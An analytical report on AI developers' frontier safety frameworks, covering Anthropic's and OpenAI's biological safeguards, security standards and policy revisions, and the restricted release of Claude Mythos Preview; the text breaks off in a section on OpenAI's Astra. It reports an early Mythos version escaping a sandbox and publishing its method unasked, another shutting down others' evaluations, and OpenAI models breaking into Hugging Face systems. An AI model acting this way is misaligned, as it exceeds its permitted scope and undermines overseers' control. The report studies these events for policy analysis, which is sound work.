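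OpenAI applied the threshold on 17 July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Its system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, reports no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the agent as High anyway, because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and a series of small improvements could add up to cross it.

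OpenAI explicitly attributed the safeguards to its Preparedness Framework. It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on biology that could be used for good or ill. A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic and passes anything related to biology to a second model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI can ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. Like Anthropic, it pays researchers to report universal jailbreaks, and it was developing a programme to give vetted organisations fuller access. It took the same precautionary approach to its next major model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*.

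*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an analysis on LessWrong, pointed out that the agent had performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, but that OpenAI's argument for releasing it had changed. For the first time, the company was relying on its safeguards to make a system safe, and not just on the system's lack of dangerous abilities. There was also some evidence that the agent was more capable than o3. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. But the results left OpenAI considerable room to decide either way.

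The table sets these cases beside other developers. "Unclear" does not mean that a developer has no safeguard.

| Developer | Date and safeguard | Framework in force? | Did it call for the safeguard? | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025: monitor for o3 and o4-mini | Yes, since December 2023 | Not yet, as both models were below High | Preparing for more capable models |
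| Anthropic | May 2025: ASL-3 measures for Claude Opus 4 | Yes, since September 2023 | Yes, unless Anthropic could show the model was far enough below the threshold | It could not rule out that the model needed them |
| OpenAI | July 2025: monitoring of all ChatGPT agent traffic | Yes | Yes, once OpenAI treated the system as High | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| xAI | August 2025: must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries on an internal test | Yes, with the final version published that month | Yes, as a condition of deployment | Preventing misuse |
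| Google DeepMind | By April 2026: mitigations for higher-risk capabilities in Gemini models | Yes, since May 2024 | Yes, for models that reach its thresholds | Higher-risk capabilities |
| Meta | April 2026: Muse Spark, with a claimed 98% refusal rate on bioweapons | Yes | Unclear; it depends on the risk level Meta assigned | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai | Unclear | No full framework by mid-2026 | No | Unclear |

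The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta's refusal rate come from *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), a survey of the field. Zhu found no additional developers with a framework, so the last row had probably not changed by September 2026.

The safeguards in the table differ in strength as well as date. Anthropic and OpenAI published results from people who tried to break their protections. Meta and xAI reported refusal rates, which depend heavily on how hard the test is. A model may refuse nearly every plain request for help with a weapon and still help a skilled attacker. These refusal rates therefore cannot show that Meta or xAI reached the robustness that Karnofsky credits to Anthropic's policy.

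The Chinese developers have no framework, but they also differ from Anthropic in publishing the weights of many of their models. Without that second difference, they would be the most useful comparison. People who download the weights can run a model without a classifier. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that safeguards might be impossible to defend in tests if a developer released the weights, because users could probably remove them with further training. If a Chinese developer has no equivalent of ASL-3, publishing the weights may explain that just as well as lacking a framework does.

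### Policy, shared evidence or a new industry standard

Shared evidence of rising capability best explains the timing of these protections. Models at several companies became noticeably better at biology in the same period, and Anthropic and OpenAI consulted some of the same experts, including SecureBio. Both companies concluded that an attacker would need sustained help over weeks or months. An October 2025 update in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the same precaution among developers generally. OpenAI's monitor for o3 is the clearest sign that a company might act on this evidence before its framework required it to.

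But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had shown that its model was dangerous, and a company with no policy could reasonably have waited to find out. At Anthropic, the question was still open nine months later, and its rule for cases of doubt required it to protect the model in the meantime. The frameworks also helped produce some of the evidence, because both companies ran their capability tests partly to find out whether a model had reached a threshold.

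Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day under ASL-2, according to the system card for the two models. The same managers, with the same attitude to risk and the same worries about liability, gave the two models different protections, so general caution at Anthropic cannot explain the decision by itself. The policy can, because Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold. But sensible managers with no policy might also have kept the expensive safeguards for the more dangerous model, so the comparison does not separate the policy's effect from that of the test results.

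The evidence gives less support to the idea that one company set a standard and the others followed, at least among the leaders. Anthropic published its classifier method in January 2025, OpenAI put a monitor on its models in April, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI launched its fuller system in July. By then OpenAI had been working on biological and chemical safeguards for more than a year, so that work can't have started in response to Claude Opus 4.

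The companies paid attention to each other's work. Cunningham and colleagues compared their two-stage design with OpenAI's, explaining that their own first stage looks for jailbreak attempts rather than a topic. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, recommended OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent as a model for other developers. Such pressure may have mattered more to companies that acted later, such as Meta, but neither source shows that it led any of them to add a safeguard. If it did, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks would also have affected companies whose own frameworks changed nothing.

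Anthropic would probably have had some kind of classifier against biological misuse in 2025 even without its policy. It had used simpler filters since 2023, and OpenAI had added a monitor to models it did not consider High. Karnofsky makes the narrower and more plausible claim that the policy made the protections considerably stronger than they would otherwise have been. The documents from early 2025 fit that claim, and so does the amount of work involved, much of which Anthropic did while the classifiers were still expensive to run and no law required them.

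These safeguards may depend less on the policy now. The classifiers use a small fraction of the computing power they once did and refuse only one request in 2,000, so a company has much less to gain by switching them off. Anthropic might well keep them today without any policy, but it had to develop them in 2024 and early 2025, before it knew how little computing power they would eventually need.

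## Security requirements that Anthropic narrowed and then withdrew

Classifiers can't protect a model once someone has stolen its weights. ASL-3 therefore included a security standard alongside the deployment measures that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic rewrote that standard in 2024 and narrowed it again in May 2025, eight days before putting it into effect. In February 2026 it stopped promising to reach the security level above ASL-3.

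### The standard before May 2025

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) set out specific security measures and a general promise to make theft unlikely, or very expensive for a state. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the measures with a description of the result security should achieve. Anthropic also published a list of planned controls on its website at that time, but called it non-binding.

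The new standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) covered attacks by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded both state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous.

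Anthropic described this change as a clarification. But a state that wanted a leading AI model's weights would probably target the company that had them, so the new wording dropped most of the promise to make such a theft expensive.

The website list gives some idea of how far the standard went beyond existing practice. Employees would need a colleague's approval and a hardware key to access model weights. Staff computers would run only approved software, fake weights would serve as bait for intruders, and specialists would sweep the offices for listening devices. Seven months before it needed the standard, Anthropic wrote that many of the measures were already in place, but it did not say which. Some of the standard therefore codified existing practice, and the rest of the list is a fair record of what Anthropic planned to do.

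Anthropic also expected that meeting the standard would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees working on security or closely related tasks.

If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic did not have it, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it could not do that either, it had to delete the weights. While it lacked ASL-3 security, it could not train any model of equal or greater capability.

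### The amendment on insiders

In a footnote to Version 2.1, Anthropic said it would "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the footnote to exclude all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It defined a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

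| Insider | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who can request temporary access | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Employee with lasting access | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Employee working for a state | Excluded only if highly sophisticated | Excluded |

"Sophisticated" here refers to access, not skill. An engineer with lasting access who simply copied the weights onto a drive would count as a sophisticated insider. One control Anthropic planned in 2024 was to end lasting access to weights and have employees request temporary access instead. Anthropic could still use that control, but the exclusion meant that the standard no longer required protection against the employees who make those requests.

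A critic would say that Anthropic weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Employees with access are best placed to steal a model, so excluding them could remove most of the insider risk from the standard. Suppose that 150 of a company's 1,000 employees can get access and account for 90 percent of the chance of an inside theft. To mitigate most of the risk, the company must guard against at least some of those 150. Under the amended footnote, it has to guard only against the other 850, who account for 10 percent.

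Anthropic defended the change in its changelog by arguing that insider theft mattered little for the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. The biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but the main worry with those was that the model itself would sabotage the company's work.

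This argument about likelihood is reasonable, though a single insider who posted the weights online could also give many people a model without safeguards. It does not explain the timing, because Anthropic had published version 2.1, with the same thresholds and the broader promise on insiders, only six weeks earlier. The difference was that the company was now about to have to meet the standard.

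Karnofsky recalled confusion inside Anthropic about what ASL-3 security meant. Some people thought it should stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it did not extend to sophisticated insiders. If he is right, the amendment settled this disagreement in favour of the less demanding reading. Karnofsky thought the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available. That supports the critic's view that Anthropic changed the text to match what it could do, but it also suggests that the amendment did not remove a protection that was already working.

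Anthropic published the new text with a comparison against the old one and gave its reason for the change, though it called the revision minor.

### What the company did about security

The standard still affected what Anthropic did. Karnofsky credited the policy with a concerted, company-wide push on security. He thought that because of the policy, Anthropic built up its security capacity more aggressively, focused more on protecting weights, and certainly put more work into limiting how fast data can leave its systems.

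Those limits work because the weights are large. If data can leave at one gigabyte per second, a thief can copy one terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the theft takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice the traffic and block it. The limits can also catch an employee with authorised access, if the employee has to send the weights over the network.

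Karnofsky approved of the extra capacity and considered the limits on outgoing data a reasonable bet. But he was no longer sure that weights were the best thing to protect first, and he took some responsibility for having stressed them in the past. He worried that the policy had drawn effort away from ordinary security, meaning the many small improvements that help against most kinds of attack.

He also thought Anthropic would probably meet the narrower reading of the standard even without the limits on outgoing data. The company therefore did more than its amended text required, possibly because some staff were working towards the broader reading. The narrower standard may still have gone beyond the company's existing practice, since Anthropic may have added other controls because of the policy.

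What Anthropic would have done without its policy is harder to judge for security than for jailbreaks. Karnofsky called robustness to jailbreaks an odd goal for a business, but any AI company has commercial reasons to prevent theft of its models. Anthropic's security team would surely have grown with the company anyway. The policy more plausibly affected what the team worked on. Karnofsky complains that it favoured protecting model weights over general security. If he is right, the policy changed Anthropic's practice, though perhaps not for the better.

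### Giving up the promise of the next level

In version 2.1, Anthropic had also defined two higher thresholds: substantial help to a state's weapons programme and a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. It expected to require at least ASL-4 security for the first and did require it for the second. ASL-4 security was meant to stop states from stealing the weights, but GovAI noted that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

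Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, withdrew the requirement. Anthropic said the new policy was meant to reinforce what had worked and improve what had not. The policy removed the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable, and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a light revision published that April, says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

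Anthropic's framework had reached version 3.4 by July. That version, the newest in the changelog, keeps this division. The table shows the security provisions for three of the framework's thresholds. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks security for model weights on a five-level scale.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
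| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security at roughly RAND's level 4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, with AI searching them for threats | Roughly level 4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive |

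GovAI stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and that the update weakened only its commitment to stronger safeguards in future. The last recommendation also shows that Anthropic thinks protection against trusted insiders is necessary at some point. Anthropic excluded those insiders from the scope of ASL-3, and it now recommends guarding against them for more dangerous models but does not promise to do so itself.

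Karnofsky gave three main reasons for the rewrite.

First, Karnofsky argued that Anthropic could not reach the next level in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then unless the company paused, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect was similar. He cited RAND's judgement that its level 5 is not currently possible. But GovAI equates the ASL-4 security standard with RAND's level 4, so RAND's judgement does not show that ASL-4 was out of reach. That claim rests on Karnofsky's own judgement of how long the work would take.

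Second, he argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would not help. Some rivals close behind would treat it as an opportunity. He also did not expect it to alarm governments, because there may be a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. A company that paused then would seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic concedes in its text that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen".

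GovAI's researchers gave more weight to a pause's value as a signal. They thought a pause could have prompted action on the shared problem, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk while still justifying deployment would not get the same reaction. They also argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation.

Third, Karnofsky thought the prospect of a pause was harming Anthropic's assessment of risk, because it created pressure to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds. Anthropic had a related difficulty with the lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could do a junior researcher's job. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version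 3.0 removed that threshold.

Removing the consequences may well make the assessments more honest, but Anthropic no longer has to stop if an assessment shows high risk. The company can still choose to stop, and wrote in version 3.1 that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

GovAI researchers considered two alternatives to withdrawing the commitment. Anthropic could have kept it and paused, but they thought this would leave the company behind other developers. Anthropic could also have kept the commitment and invoked the clause that let it lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them, but they thought this would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. They preferred that Anthropic withdraw the commitment openly, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

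### Whether the old policy was a promise

Oliver Habryka, who had doubted in 2023 that the policy would ever cause a pause, objected to how Anthropic had talked about it. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast like Ulysses, so that it could not change course later. When people pointed out that Anthropic could revise the text, he said, others often dismissed or insulted them. He therefore regarded version 3.0 as a meaningful breach of a promise, even though the written policy had always allowed changes.

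Karnofsky agreed that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he thought such promises were a mistake in a field that changes so fast. He also denied that the company could revise the policy whenever it liked, saying that he had first pushed for the rewrite in February 2025 and it had taken a year.

Karnofsky was already arguing for a different kind of policy three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The company activated it anyway, so it still treated the old requirements as in force while it was reconsidering them.

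Habryka's testimony is evidence about how much the commitment changed Anthropic's practice, as well as about the company's honesty. If employees sincerely believed that Anthropic would have to stop without adequate security, they had a strong reason to get the security work done, whatever the company's leaders privately expected. That belief could have changed practice even if a pause was never likely. However, employees may have been more emphatic with a critic than they were in planning meetings, so what they told Habryka is only indirect evidence of how they worked. The revision makes the same effect harder to repeat, because staff and outsiders have less reason to believe the next commitment.

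Habryka concluded more broadly that commitments of the form "if a model becomes this dangerous, we will do that" are dead, and that people should press governments to slow AI down directly. Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less political support for an immediate slowdown. The activation of ASL-3 also counts against the strongest form of Habryka's claim. When Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it applied the safeguards it had promised for that case. His claim fits the higher thresholds much better, because Anthropic withdrew the requirement for them before any model triggered it.

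### What version 3 still requires

Anthropic now describes its own plans as "those which we expect to achieve regardless of what any other company does". A policy written this way records what the company already plans to do, so it hardly goes beyond those plans. It may still lead the company to do more than it would have done without the policy, because plans can slip and a published plan is more embarrassing to drop. Anthropic relies on that pressure in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

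The promise to keep ASL-3 protections codifies existing practice. It could become more demanding if the protections start to hinder Anthropic's work. For example, limits on outgoing data might slow down researchers who need to move large files, and a company without such a promise could quietly relax them. But version 3.4 mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls" and allows the details to change, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had weakened the protections.

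GovAI explained that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it might lower if rivals did not match them. Under the policy, it now starts from a lower level and promises more only if rivals adopt strong measures or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic therefore promises the least in a close race in which some competitors are careless, a situation it considers likely enough to prepare for.

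Version 3 could add most through its new procedural duties. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks and report any significant change in its safeguards since the last report. If it relies on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

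GovAI found that no other leading company explained such decisions in a structured way. It also noted that California's law and the EU Code already call for companies to provide broadly similar information. Anthropic would therefore have had to gather much of it anyway, and the policy mainly adds public disclosure of the reasoning.

An external review could test that reasoning, but Anthropic must commission one only if the report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer then sees nearly all of the report and publishes an assessment. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic was already seeking reviews before they were required, but did not want to guarantee them until it had more experience and suitable reviewers.

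Anthropic has since strengthened these rules in one respect and weakened them in another. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewer. In July it made the threshold for automated research harder to reach. Under version 3.1, a model could cross the threshold if AI tools doubled the rate of progress, even if they only offset a slowdown. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic argued that steady progress is not the runaway acceleration it wants to detect, but the change delays the point at which a review could become compulsory.

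The July version also reduced the number of employees to whom Anthropic promises to show the complete report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Employee access was one of the checks on excessive redaction, though Anthropic must now also disclose each redaction it makes.

### Requirements revised as they came due

The changes to the security standard fit a pattern. Several times, Anthropic's policy required more than the company was doing or planned to do, and Anthropic changed the policy.

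| Date | Requirement | Anthropic's position at the time | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test models every three months | Latest tests were three days late | Extended to six months |
| October 2024 | Leave a sixfold safety buffer in tests | Tests in one field were not designed to establish it | Replaced by informal forecasts |
| March 2025 | Define ASL-4 tests by the time it developed ASL-3 models | First ASL-3 model was two months from release | Promise dropped |
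| May 2025 | Mitigate most insider risk | Staff disagreed about what the standard covered | Employees with access to weights excluded |
| February 2026 | Write a case on misalignment risks once a model could do a junior researcher's job | Increasingly hard to rule out | Threshold removed |
| February 2026 | Protect weights from states at the next level | No plausible path without a pause, in Karnofsky's view | Became an industry recommendation |

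Anthropic had a safety argument for most of these revisions. For example, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. A policy that never changed would probably have been worse, and being three days late is weak evidence that a company cannot keep a schedule. But Anthropic came to accept these reasons at about the time each requirement became inconvenient, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it made the changes because of what it had learned or to avoid the requirements.

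A developer can also remove a requirement from its framework while continuing the practice. Before Anthropic removed the requirement for a written case on misalignment, it had promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks before version 3.0 of the framework came out.

By contrast, Anthropic kept its requirement for robust protection against biological misuse and did the work to meet it. That goal turned out to be achievable, and the company never had to choose between reaching it and halting development. Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 security was achievable on one reading and ambitious on the other, and the ASL-4 goals were far from achievable. If he is right, frameworks can move a company somewhat beyond its plans, but a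 requirement that goes much further is likely to lead the company to revise the framework.

Other developers have weakened commitments too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reported that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. It also warned that outsiders cannot tell sensible adaptation from retreat unless developers publish change logs and explain their changes. Anthropic's unusually full changelog makes its revisions easy to trace, which may make it look worse than companies that explain less.

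xAI is the closest parallel, because it dropped the capability thresholds in its draft framework after Grok 4 had exceeded the ones for cybersecurity. Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is similar in content, but there is no public evidence that a Meta model was near the high risk level when the company made it. Revisions do not always weaken a framework, either. Both companies published or updated fuller frameworks in 2026 as legal deadlines approached, when leaving the text alone could have put them in breach of the law.

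## Claude Mythos Preview: a restriction the framework did not require

Six weeks after version 3.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model could find and exploit previously unknown software vulnerabilities with little human help, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic therefore did more than it had promised, whereas with the security standard it had promised more than it was doing and then changed the promise.

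### What the model could do and who got it

Anthropic's older cybersecurity tests had become too easy to be informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking puzzles that the company took from Cybench, a public benchmark, in all ten attempts. In a harder test, Anthropic gave the model a set of crashes from version 147 of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn one into an attack that runs the attacker's own code. In earlier work, Claude Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview reliably recognised the most exploitable bugs and built working attacks from four of them, though the test left out some of the browser's normal defences.

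Outside testers had Mythos Preview attack a simulated corporate network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It was the first frontier model to finish the task. The testers concluded that it could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own. It failed in a simulated industrial environment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated test computer).

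More than 50 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to *6 Cybersecurity Steps You Should Take After Anthropic’s Claude Mythos*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Anthropic's terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their use with classifiers but did not block requests, because defenders often need to make the same requests as attackers. Its main safeguard was therefore its choice of partners.

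### Why the policy did not call for the restriction

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, has thresholds for four dangers, and cyberattacks are not among them. For the four it does cover, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low:

| Danger covered by version 3.0 | Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Making known chemical or biological weapons | Risk very low but not negligible, with protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
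| Making new ones | Threshold not crossed; risk would stay low even after general release, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage by the model itself | Risk very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Automating research | Threshold not crossed, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |

The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, came closer to covering the case. It listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to test for this capability, but for models with advanced cyber capabilities it promised only to consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments", which is close to what it did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic dropped the entry from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, the day its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview.

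The finding on automated research mattered most, because in version 3.0 Anthropic promises to delay a deployment only for models past the automated research threshold, and only if Anthropic is clearly in the lead or its rivals have strong safety measures. A model crosses the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's index of model capabilities had recently been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where analysts placed the change in trend. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers.

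Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that overall progress would double only if this gain were roughly ten times larger, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that calculation implies a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30 percent. But if progress rose with the square root of productivity, a fourfold gain would double it and put the model at the threshold. The policy may therefore have come closer to restricting Mythos Preview than the footnote suggests, though because of a different danger from the one that worried Anthropic.

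The footnote also covers only the voluntary policy. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which California law requires it to follow, covers cyberattacks. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes Anthropic's approach to mitigation. Anthropic may therefore have been legally required to restrict the model, even though its voluntary policy did not require it to. OpenAI, by contrast, has a cyber threshold in its main framework.

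### The review before internal use

Anthropic also introduced a new check before its staff could use the model widely. Previously, staff could start using an early version once tests during training suggested it was ready. This time, Anthropic let only a small testing group use the model in its internal coding tools for 24 hours, while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments of whether it would act against the company. For example, the team replayed a week of real requests to Anthropic's coding agents and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and research leaders then lifted the restriction.

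Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring the model in everyday use and further tests. When a tester told one early version to break out of a sandbox and send a message, it did so, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Another early version, told to stop one evaluation, also shut down colleagues' evaluations. Anthropic admitted that the 24-hour check had not tested the model hard enough in long autonomous sessions, but considered the check worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models.

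Version 3.0 did not require this 24-hour review. Anthropic planned systematic alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for models past the threshold for automated research. It also had to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model posed significant extra risk. Neither provision required staff to wait for test results. Earlier versions had called for access controls and monitoring when staff used a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, but not for a review of this kind. Anthropic described the review as a new step, taken because the model had improved so much during training.

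In the same weeks, Anthropic may have done less than its policy required. Version 3.0 of the policy requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, but does not define public deployment. An online post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, pointed out that some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. It argued that giving the model to the first partners should count as public deployment, and that Anthropic had therefore probably published too late.

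The post was less sure that Anthropic had broken the 30-day rule for internal models. Anthropic published its discussion 42 days after staff began using Mythos Preview, but the 30 days start only when the company determines that the rule applies, and it has no deadline for deciding. In May, Anthropic revised its approach to updates on the risks of individual models, but did not say whether this complaint was the reason. If the post is right, the company failed to meet a reporting duty in its policy while accepting a much more burdensome restriction that the policy did not require.

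### What could explain the restraint

The case supports the view that something other than a framework can restrain a developer. Anthropic's voluntary policy did not cover cyberattacks in any depth, yet the company withheld the model. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, before any company had a framework. Mythos Preview is also a rare case in which Anthropic responded to a severe danger when its voluntary policy required nothing. This weakens the argument that only the policy can explain the biological safeguards on Claude Opus 4, because a company that restricted one dangerous model without being required to might also have chosen to add safeguards to another.

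But Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger in 2026. Mythos Preview had found and exploited real vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, whereas with Claude Opus 4 the company only knew that it could not rule the danger out. A developer may not need a framework to make it respond to a danger it has seen for itself, but may still need one when it is unsure whether the danger exists.

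Anthropic's decision also does not show how other developers would behave. Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "responsible, yet ultimately voluntary" and warned that little would reliably compel the next developer with such a model to do the same.

The policy may still have helped indirectly, through the testing and tools Anthropic had developed under it. In version 2.2, Anthropic had committed to testing cyber capabilities and had raised the idea of limiting access. The classifiers that monitored Glasswing partners used a technique similar to the one Anthropic had developed for its biological safeguards, which Karnofsky credits largely to the policy. Anthropic had also vetted organisations that wanted exemptions from those safeguards.

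However, Anthropic had other reasons to test for cyber risk. Before it had a policy, it had already promised the White House that it would. The evidence that led to the restriction came from trying the model on real software, which did not depend on a threshold in the policy. The monitoring tools are the best-documented link between the policy and the restriction, but Anthropic could have limited access to a few dozen trusted organisations without them. The policy probably made the restricted release easier to supervise, but there is little evidence that it led Anthropic to choose one.

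Anthropic also had business reasons to restrict the model. If attackers had used it in a wave of break-ins, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and lost customers. The $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing was expensive, but it also introduced the model to some of the world's largest companies.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Amodei presents this as a way to raise standards across the industry, and he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But if he is right about recruits and customers, restraint can also benefit a company commercially, so a company could choose it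 without a framework or much concern for safety.

The law gave Anthropic a further reason for caution, at least in Europe. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, companies that have signed the EU Code of Practice, as Anthropic has, may put a model on the European market only if they judge its systemic risk acceptable. The relevant risks include offensive cyber capabilities, and fines for breaking the rules can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. There is less evidence that a government asked for the restriction. Government organisations were among those that tested the model, but Anthropic said it restricted access because general access could help attackers.

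These explanations are compatible, and the public documents do not show how much weight Anthropic's leaders gave each. The direct evidence of danger explains why the company acted when it did, and any of the business or legal reasons could have strengthened the case. The voluntary policy did not require the restriction, but a requirement from another source cannot be ruled out.

### Later releases and measures outside the policy

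In the system card, Anthropic said it planned to block prohibited cyber uses, and many or most high-risk ones, in future models for general release. It later released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with safeguards. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups (prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign) and allows, monitors or blocks them depending on the group. Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit ways around these safeguards. But when Anthropic (2026) updated its account of its commitments that July, it still did not list cyberattacks among the dangers covered by the voluntary policy's thresholds.

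The US government also temporarily restricted access, and Anthropic later re-deployed Fable 5 worldwide. The government's action makes the company's later restraint harder to interpret, because a developer may add safeguards or delay a release to avoid another intervention. Anthropic made its decision on Mythos Preview before those restrictions, so that decision is better evidence of what the company would do by choice.

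In autumn 2026, Anthropic also committed to bringing in embedded evaluators, which its policy did not require. These are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could see much more of how the company works than the policy's external reviewers, who assess a report that Anthropic has written. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some, and Amodei described the commitment as voluntary and unilateral. By then, the White House had called for similar steps across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence.

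In his November essay, Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the pace of frontier development. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following them voluntarily, to show that it believed in them, and hoped to formalise those steps over time. If Anthropic or a legislature turns the principles into written rules, those rules will partly codify existing practice, but Anthropic will have adopted some of that practice to promote the rules.

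## OpenAI's Astra: a threshold reached during development

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, unlike Anthropic's voluntary policy, has thresholds for cyberattacks. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it might have reached the higher threshold, Critical, and on 1 September announced that Astra had reached it. No OpenAI model had reached Critical before, so this was the first test of the framework's strictest rules on development. But two other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems a few weeks earlier, so OpenAI was already changing how it trained and tested its models.

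### From the break-in to the release

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed pre-release model, the two models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

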